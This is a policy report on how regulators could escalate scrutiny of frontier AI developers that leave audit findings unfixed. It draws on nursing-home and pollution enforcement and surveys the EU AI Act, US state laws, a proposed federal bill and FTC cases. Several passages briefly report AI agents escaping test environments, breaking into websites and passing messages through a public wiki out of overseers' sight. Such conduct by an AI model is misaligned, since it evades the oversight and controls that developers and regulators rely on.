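The US has used a system much like Harrington's for nursing homes since 1998. The Special Focus Facility programme covers 88 of the country's worst homes at a time. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs it, requires inspections at least every six months, about twice as often as at other homes. If inspectors keep finding serious faults, the penalties must get heavier. Under CMS's *Revisions to the Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program* (2022), a home graduates from the programme after two consecutive routine inspections with no serious deficiencies and no more than 12 lesser ones, provided complaints have revealed no serious problems in between.

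GAO's *Poorly Performing Nursing Homes* (2010) reported that homes often improved while they were in the programme. But when the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) followed 495 homes that graduated between 2013 and 2022, its report, *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025), found that 318 of them (64 percent) had another serious deficiency within three years. Seventeen did so badly that they went back into the programme, one of them twice.

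The Parkview nursing home left the programme in 2014 after 15 months. KFF Health News reports that a few months later Elaine Fisher, a 74-year-old resident who had lost the use of her legs, slid out of her wheelchair. The home promised to put a nonskid pad on the chair but did not. She slipped twice more and broke her hip the last time. Parkview's fines after leaving the programme totalled $126,300.

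The 64 percent figure somewhat overstates the relapse, because it counts homes with even one serious deficiency in three years, a test some ordinary homes would also fail. Not all these homes were timing their compliance. About 15 percent of homes stayed in the programme for two years or more, which suggests that some could not improve even under close watch. But one state agency told the inspector general that some homes prioritised getting off the list over making lasting changes.

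The programme was also weaker in practice than on paper. The median fine was $9,750. When policy required a heavier penalty for another serious deficiency, CMS did not impose one in a quarter of cases. It rarely expelled a home from Medicare and Medicaid, partly because the residents would have had to move, sometimes far from their families. One home stayed in the programme for more than five years and was cited for 195 deficiencies before CMS ended its funding.

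Three years after graduating, the homes that had kept their improvements provided about 20 minutes more nursing care per resident per day than those that had not. This fits Harrington's model, in which compliance has a cost in every period. A home can hire nurses to pass its inspections and cut their hours once it graduates. The difference in care does not prove, however, that staffing was the reason some homes kept their improvements.

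CMS calls this pattern "yo-yo" noncompliance. Since 2022 it has monitored homes for three years after they graduate and threatened tougher penalties for those that relapse. This is similar to raising the chance of inspection in Harrington's ordinary group. HHS OIG also wanted CMS to rely less on fines and more on remedies such as directed plans of correction, which set out what a home must change. CMS disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented in June 2026.

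### Escalation in air pollution enforcement

Escalation seems to have worked better on factories and power plants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes plants as compliant, regular violators or high-priority violators. The last category is for especially serious or repeated violations, and a plant can leave it only after resolving all its outstanding violations. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated how much this system reduces pollution.

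Their working paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes the data, which cover 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Scrutiny rose steeply from one category to the next:

| Status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

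One large Texas oil refinery entered the top category in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and the plant leaked benzene. The following year it had a minor release of a kind it had had before, and the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The extra scrutiny and higher fines continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it left the category in 2013.

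The EPA had never dropped escalation, so Blundell and colleagues had to simulate what would happen if it did. They first estimated how likely regulators were to inspect, fine or reclassify a plant given its history, industry and region. They then used the timing of plants' investments to infer how costly managers found enforcement and pollution controls. For example, a plant that invests to avoid modest fines probably finds the investment cheap. With these estimates, they could calculate how plants would behave if regular and high-priority violators faced the same fines.

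In the published results, removing escalation while keeping total fines the same would raise pollution damage by 164 percent. Keeping pollution at its existing level without escalation would require 519 percent more in fines. In the working paper, which has slightly different totals, these increases occur because the plants with the most expensive repairs would put them off without escalation, raising the share of plants in the top category from 1.3 percent to 30 percent.

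These figures depend heavily on the model. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised damage by only about 21 percent. Removing escalation in their simulation also removed any burden from the high-priority label itself, so the estimate includes more than the effect of rising fines. Doubling the top fines reduced damage by less than 3 percent.

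#### Making it costly to be watched

In the version of the model that treats plants as identical, being a high-priority violator burdened a plant as much as an extra fine of $10,900 per quarter, which is more than the average fine in that category. Blundell and colleagues suggest that the label may hurt a plant's reputation and its relations with the surrounding community.

A cost like this changes Harrington's arithmetic. In the example where both groups have a 0.5 chance of inspection, suppose being watched costs a firm 12 per period even if it complies. A firm that complies only while watched now pays 10 + 12 = 22 in half the periods and nothing in the rest, or 11 on average. Complying all the time costs 10, so the firm does best by never entering the watched group, and the regulator gets full compliance without raising the fine.

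Even when fines are small, a regulator could put pressure on an AI developer by making it pay for an independent monitor or wait for extra tests before releasing a model. A few weeks' delay could matter far more to a large developer than a fine of a few million dollars. These requirements can still burden a company after it has fixed the fault, so the regulator would need clear conditions for ending them.

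The pollution controls in the study also differ from nursing hours in that many are equipment, which stays in place after the extra inspections stop. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* (2015) proposes using this difference by having regulators consider both a firm's past compliance and whether it has adopted cleaner technology when they decide how closely to watch it. An AI regulator could likewise keep a developer under close scrutiny until the developer has built the correction into its systems, since a promise that staff will check the logs by hand would be easier to abandon.

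### Which assumptions fail for AI developers?

Harrington's system saves inspectors' time when there are too many firms to watch closely. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator with enough expert staff could examine all of them every year. That would avoid leaving most of them unwatched, but it would also weaken the regulator's leverage, because a developer that faces the same scrutiny whatever it does gains nothing from a clean audit. The closely watched group would need to face some further burden that a developer could escape by fixing its faults.

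The penalties would also be hard to set correctly with so few companies. Friesen assumes that the regulator knows what compliance costs, and Raymond (1999) finds in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. Blundell and colleagues found escalation more valuable when plants differed, but they could infer those differences from more than two million quarterly records. An AI regulator would have only a few companies' own estimates of what a safeguard costs, and the companies would have a reason to exaggerate.

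The model also assumes that the rule and the cost of complying stay the same from one period to the next. An AI developer may replace an AI model or move its agents to a new platform between audits, so a clean result may describe a system the developer no longer uses. The regulator would have to retest the control after each major change, even if the next yearly audit was months away.

Rapid change also weakens the threat of future scrutiny. The worked example gave future and present costs equal weight, but a company in a race may care much more about this year. Under Friesen's formula, the firm in the first version of the example stops complying even while watched if it values a cost in the next period at less than about 61 percent of the same cost now. When the chance of inspection in the ordinary group is 0.5, the threshold rises to 80 percent, because a clean inspection then reduces later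 scrutiny by less. A developer that believes a six-month lead will decide the race could easily fall below either figure. Its managers may be even more short-sighted, since *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) finds that executive pay contracts often undermine efforts to deter corporate wrongdoing.

The most serious problem is the time before the regulator catches anyone. In the first version of the example, a firm violates for an average of ten periods (two and a half years, if each period is a quarter) before an inspector finds out, and then pays nothing for that first offence. This delay may be tolerable for a pollutant whose harm depends mainly on the total released, because later compliance still reduces the total. But if someone steals a dangerous model during that time, closer inspection afterwards cannot get it back. For faults that could allow such harm,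 the regulator would have to require a correction at the first finding, and use the watched group to check that the correction lasts.

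## Who can order a frontier AI developer to fix a problem?

An authority needs legal power to require a correction at the first finding, and as of December 2026 only a few have much of it over frontier AI developers. The European Commission has the widest range of powers, from demanding documents to taking a model off the market. Illinois, California and New York rely on fines of a few million dollars at most. The US federal government has forced a developer to withdraw two models, but it used export law and published no finding. None of these authorities is required to act when a developer leaves an audit finding unfixed.

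### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to test these models, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

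A case can begin with a warning from a scientific panel, to which the European Commission has recruited 60 outside experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. Recital 163, in the Act's preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the Commission could lawfully take no action on an alert.

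Other people can also report faults to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, and a second channel for companies that build products on the developer's models. A contracted evaluator could probably use the first. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a member of the public who had only read a published finding could not use it.

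The AI Office can demand documents and other information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to "request" measures. These requests are effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a developer that fails to carry them out. It can require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. It can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also require a developer to restrict,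 withdraw or recall a model.

The provision that lets the Commission require compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. On a literal reading, if METR found that a developer had twice failed to repair the same safeguard, the Commission could not order the repair based on METR's report alone. The AI Office would first have to evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so, and the evaluation would have to raise a serious concern. Oddly, the text does not require such an evaluation before a model is recalled, only that the recall be necessary and appropriate.

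The Commission can avoid this problem if the developer cooperates. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before requesting a measure, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This may be the easiest way to fix a fault that auditors keep finding, since the developer proposes the remedy.

The Commission can also fine a developer directly for breaching Article 55. Article 101 limits fines to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. An earlier audit report would help it do so, because a company that had read about a fault could hardly claim not to know about it. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration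 of the breach when setting the amount, so it could fine a developer more for leaving a fault unfixed for a year, although the article does not list repetition as a separate factor.

### What the Commission has done so far

In its guidance on the AI Office's new powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not sufficient. The guidance sets no deadline after which a dialogue counts as having failed. The Fed's guidance had a similar gap when Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity findings stayed open.

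The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Questions about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. More than 30 companies received a separate set of questions about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

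The Commission's safety questions included how much access developers give external evaluators and how they take account of outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Full answers could show whether developers had made some of the repairs that the Belfer Center could not find on the public record. Euractiv adds that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The EU can therefore penalise repeated failure, at least when a company does not answer the Commission's requests.

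#### Incidents have led to more action than findings

The Commission has moved faster on incidents. In early September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

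On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report incidents cannot solve that problem, because companies can only report what they have noticed.

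The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers could partly fill the gap left by the six-day outside inquiry at OpenAI, which did not cover the company's planned fixes.

By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are its mildest formal power, although it had publicly threatened its most severe measure within the previous four months.

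That is not especially slow for a new regulator, but a case could run into legal trouble. The Act exempts some research activities, and the agents escaped during the companies' internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If it does not, the EU's strongest powers would not cover some of the incidents that most alarmed it.

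The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reported, before the Office's full powers began, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Uuk describes an open letter in which three non-profit groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with the Act's full range of sanctions. They also called for more capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties currently rely on self-declarations.

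### The Digital Services Act's duty to answer

The EU already has a firmer rule for audits of large online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit each year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. The platform then has one month to adopt a written report on how it will carry out the measures. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative steps it has taken.

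A platform may lawfully reject an audit recommendation if it gives the Commission its reasons. The Commission can still fine it up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for the underlying breach, so relying on weak reasons is risky. The AI Act has no equivalent for frontier developers. The Commission sought similar information in August, but it would have to ask again after each new audit.

### Illinois

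Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

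The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. That part requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit covers the company's commitments as well as its paperwork. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation and include any recommendations for improvement. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act entitles these officials to see the report on request, but only with redactions.

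#### Can a developer ignore its auditor?

A developer can ignore an auditor's recommendation. The Act sets penalties for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, skipping the audit, failing to report a critical safety incident, and violating the company's own framework, but not for rejecting an auditor's advice. The developer does not have to reply to the auditor either, and the next auditor has no specific duty to check whether the developer followed last year's recommendations.

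A fault can still be a violation even if the auditor only recommends fixing it. The missing log entries in the opening example break a promise in the developer's framework, so under the Illinois law the attorney general could sue after the first audit. The audit report would be useful evidence. Cooley, another law firm, warns that such reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators".

But if the auditor recommended something the developer had never promised in its framework, such as testing the alert software every month, the developer could refuse without breaking the law. It could also remove an inconvenient promise, because the Act lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must still cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and risks from internal use, but the Act sets no minimum level of protection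 for any of them. A developer that kept failing to maintain a complete log could promise a partial one, and the next auditor would find no deviation.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour and a half. The higher limit applies to any later violation, whatever its cause, so a repeat finding has no special status. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the Act sets no criteria for when to do so. The penalty section authorizes fines but not orders to fix a problem, although the Act leaves remedies under other laws untouched.

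The Act contains one penalty that grows with delay. From 2027, large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file it or correct false information can owe $1,000 for each day it waits. Legislators could have used the same design, with larger sums, for uncorrected audit findings.

#### Which incidents must a developer report?

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Officials must review the developer's reports, but they do not have to act on them.

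The definition is narrow, since most of the qualifying incidents involve death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. It would have qualified only if the agents had deceived their developer, OpenAI, to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A state that relied on these reports could miss the smaller failures that tend to come before a large one.

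### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois use the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

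Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit, as Cooley points out, so neither produces regular findings that officials could escalate. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence before the state commits to detailed rules. The state lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. They acknowledge that California still needs a stronger system of outside assessment and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

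A voluntary review could still lead to a legal case. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. After METR's November review, for example, an official could have asked whether Anthropic misled the public by reporting without qualification that its research speed-up was below a factor of two. Anthropic would have a good defence, since the figure may have been literally true. The rule would be more useful against a developer that kept repeating a claim after an auditor showed it was wrong, because the developer could not easily claim good faith.

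### South Korea

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. These orders can cover the duty to assess and reduce risks from models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But the maximum fine for disobeying an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A large developer would probably care much more about the embarrassment of defying a government than about the fine.

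### The incomplete log under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the developer with the incomplete log, assuming that the company has annual revenue of €20 billion and still promises a complete log in its framework.

| Law | After the first finding | If the same fault is there a year later | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission may request information, evaluate the model or accept binding commitments | It has the same powers, and the fault's duration can raise a fine | €600 million |
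| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The attorney general may sue for breach of the framework | The attorney general may sue again, with a higher limit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | The attorney general may sue, but no required audit would reveal the fault | The same | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The attorney general may sue, but no required audit would reveal the fault | The attorney general may sue again, with a higher limit | $1 million, then $3 million |
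| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The ministry may order a correction if the fault breaches the duty to manage risk | It may fine the company for disobeying an order | 30 million won |

Every authority in the table may choose not to act in either year. The EU's maximum fine is about 200 times the highest fine in the American states, but an attorney general who promptly sued over the log would have more effect on it than a Commission that never opened a case.

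### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The fastest forced withdrawal so far came from export controls, not from any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

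This shows that a government can get a frontier model withdrawn quickly if it has a suitable power and is willing to use it. It also supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that companies cooperate more readily with a regulator that can impose a severe sanction. OpenAI may have agreed to a request partly because it had seen, or could foresee, what an order would do.

But the order was a poor way to correct a safety fault, because the department published no finding to explain it. Outsiders could not tell what standard Anthropic had failed to meet, or whether it got its models back by fixing something. Other developers had no published standard to check their models against, unlike the paper mills that saw a regulator fine a neighbour.

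Officials can have good reasons for secrecy, since the details of a dangerous capability could help someone exploit it. They could still give the developer the full finding in private and publish the standard, the type of fault and the conditions for lifting the order. Export controls are also poorly suited to requiring better logs or a stronger safeguard, because they govern who may receive a technology. The voluntary White House accord and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers are less direct ways to get a problem fixed.

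### Proposals for federal powers

#### The FRONTIER Act

A bill sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan would give the Commerce Department an explicit power to issue emergency orders. Developers' duties would increase with their size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the preceding three years, would also have to retain an independent, government-licensed verification organisation. This organisation would continually assess whether the developer's safety measures are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

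If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

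This is the clearest link between an outside finding and a binding order in any of the American laws or proposals discussed here. The referral is compulsory, so a verifier would break the law if it withheld a dangerous finding to keep its client happy. The Secretary, however, would only have to consider an order and could decline to issue one.

The link also leaves out the faults this kind of rule most should catch. An incomplete log or a weak risk report would rarely create an imminent catastrophe, so a verifier could record the same fault year after year without having to refer it. Opponents of the 2026 banking rule similarly objected to waiting until harm is likely. The summary describes a duty to retain a verifier but no general duty to act on the verifier's conclusions.

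Daily fines would partly make up for this. A large developer that broke its own framework could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so leaving the log incomplete for 90 days could cost $90 million. Unlike a single capped fine, this would give the developer a reason to fix a fault quickly. It would not help where the developer had promised little in its framework, unless the Commerce Department, which would set the minimum requirements for frameworks under the bill, made them strict enough.

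Under the bill, a developer could lose weeks of work to a provisional order that later proved unfounded, which would be a serious setback in a close race. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if it were challenged. Supporters of state regulation would lose more, because the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, such as a stricter audit rule. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could, however, opt in to enforce much of the federal law.

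The emergency power would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, an official who cited that risk to withdraw Anthropic's models would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. An official who cited another reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, might still have avoided those requirements.

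#### Amodei's plan

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader federal powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

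Evaluators who stayed inside a company would not have to wait for next year's audit to see whether a fault had returned. Legislators could also set a deadline for corrections by requiring a developer to fix the serious findings about a model before using it to build its successor, which would be a much stronger incentive than a $3 million fine.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. The charge deserves to be taken seriously when a leading developer proposes costly duties, since Anthropic can pay for resident evaluators more easily than a new company could. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the most expensive duties only to the largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its verifiers. They would then have to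 decide what to do about a smaller developer whose model is just as dangerous.

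## How can a finding bind a developer where no regulator can issue an order?

Without a law like the FRONTIER Act, US federal policy on auditing AI developers rests on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of about 300 words. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The accord gives no official the power to order a correction. But developers have legal duties to consumers, investors, customers and the people their products harm, and these can give an audit finding some force.

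### The White House accord

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

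On paper, the accord goes further than the Illinois audit law, which lets a developer reject its auditor's advice. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it has no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor and what directors must do about a serious finding. The companies do not have to publish the audit reports, so an unfixed criticism can stay private indefinitely, whereas the US audit-firm regulator publishes unfixed criticisms after 12 months.

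*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the companies agreed on at a White House meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same date, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

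The audits themselves have no deadline, so the directors could hold their January meeting before the auditor has tested anything, with only the company's own account to review. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could be checking it against weak ones.

### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, as National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains. The test also covers half-truths. If a developer publicly promises to log every blocked attempt by its AI agents and an auditor finds that it does not, the finding is evidence that the promise was false.

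The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to start by obtaining a binding order, usually through a settlement, that forbids further deception and often requires a compliance programme. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and one faulty practice can produce a very large number of violations.

The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC could enforce the accord this way. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, written about an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023, makes a similar argument. It notes that the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, though most ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the theory.

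The vagueness of the accord's commitments would give a company a better defence than its use of "should". The accord calls for "robust" controls without defining them and sets no date for fixing a problem, so a company could claim to be keeping its word while a fault stayed open for years. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the document uses "should" throughout, which could make it a statement of what companies ought to do, but this overlooks the closing sentence, where the signatories state that they are "committed to doing this". Meta would also find it harder to argue that nobody was meant to rely on the accord, because Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

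#### The Facebook orders

The FTC used this route, which can be slow, against Facebook. It accused the company of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others have it. The resulting 2012 order prohibited such misrepresentations, required a privacy programme and made Facebook hire an independent assessor to review the programme every two years for 20 years.

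The assessor, PwC, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that data on its users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, without their consent. The public did not learn the scale until journalists reported it in 2018. The FTC then investigated, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for violating the 2012 order.

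The penalty came with a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. It created a privacy committee of independent directors and required a new assessor to report to that committee every quarter. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor. These arrangements resemble the accord's third and fourth layers but were legally binding.

In May 2023 the FTC tried to tighten the order again, partly because of what the new assessor had found. According to JD Supra, the assessor had allegedly identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which the commissioners considered broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The FTC also accused the company, by then called Meta, of continuing to share users' data with some outside apps until mid-2020, although it had promised in 2018 to cut off any app that a user had not opened for 90 days.

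The proposed order would have stopped Meta from profiting from data about minors. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, it would also have barred new products and services until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses. Such a ban could hurt a technology company more than a fine. It would also make the assessor's findings directly binding, because Meta could not launch anything new until it had fixed them.

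Meta has resisted the change on several grounds. One question is whether the order required a programme that worked or only a reasonable effort to build one. EPIC, a privacy group, and its allies argued in a letter to the FTC that Meta had to do more than "try its best". Another question is whether the new restrictions are closely enough related to the old violations. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* reports that Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya doubted that the restriction on minors' data was, although he voted to start the proceeding. The condition on new products was more clearly connected to what the assessor found.

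The longest dispute has been about who may change the order. The FTC relies on a statute that lets it modify its own final orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it, as the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause* sets out. Meta argues that the 2020 settlement belongs to the federal court that approved it. The case has moved slowly:

- In January 2024, the FTC (2024) ruled that it had authority to modify consent orders.
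- In March 2024, a federal appeals court refused to pause the proceeding and found that none of Meta's five constitutional challenges was likely to succeed, according to Fortune (2024).
- In May 2025, the same court let Meta pursue its challenge before a district judge, as Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reports.
- In April 2026, the government asked the judge to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC. It argued that Meta had negotiated the settlement under a statute that allowed changes, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).
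- On 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still telling the judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, as reported by Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

The FTC's proposed restrictions were still not in force three and a half years after it acted on the assessor's findings. An AI developer could replace its models several times in that time.

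States can bring their own consumer-protection cases against developers that lie, and the penalties can be larger than the small fines in the new state AI laws. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Meta can appeal the order.

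#### The 2026 inquiry into AI developers

The FTC disclosed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies over incidents in which their agents broke into websites or misbehaved in tests. On 14 October it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. Asking for documents on both marketing and safeguards makes sense in a deception case, because the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

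Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already warned prospective shareholders that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, which examined some of the incidents for both companies. Findings that METR left out of its published reports could therefore become evidence. As of early November the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

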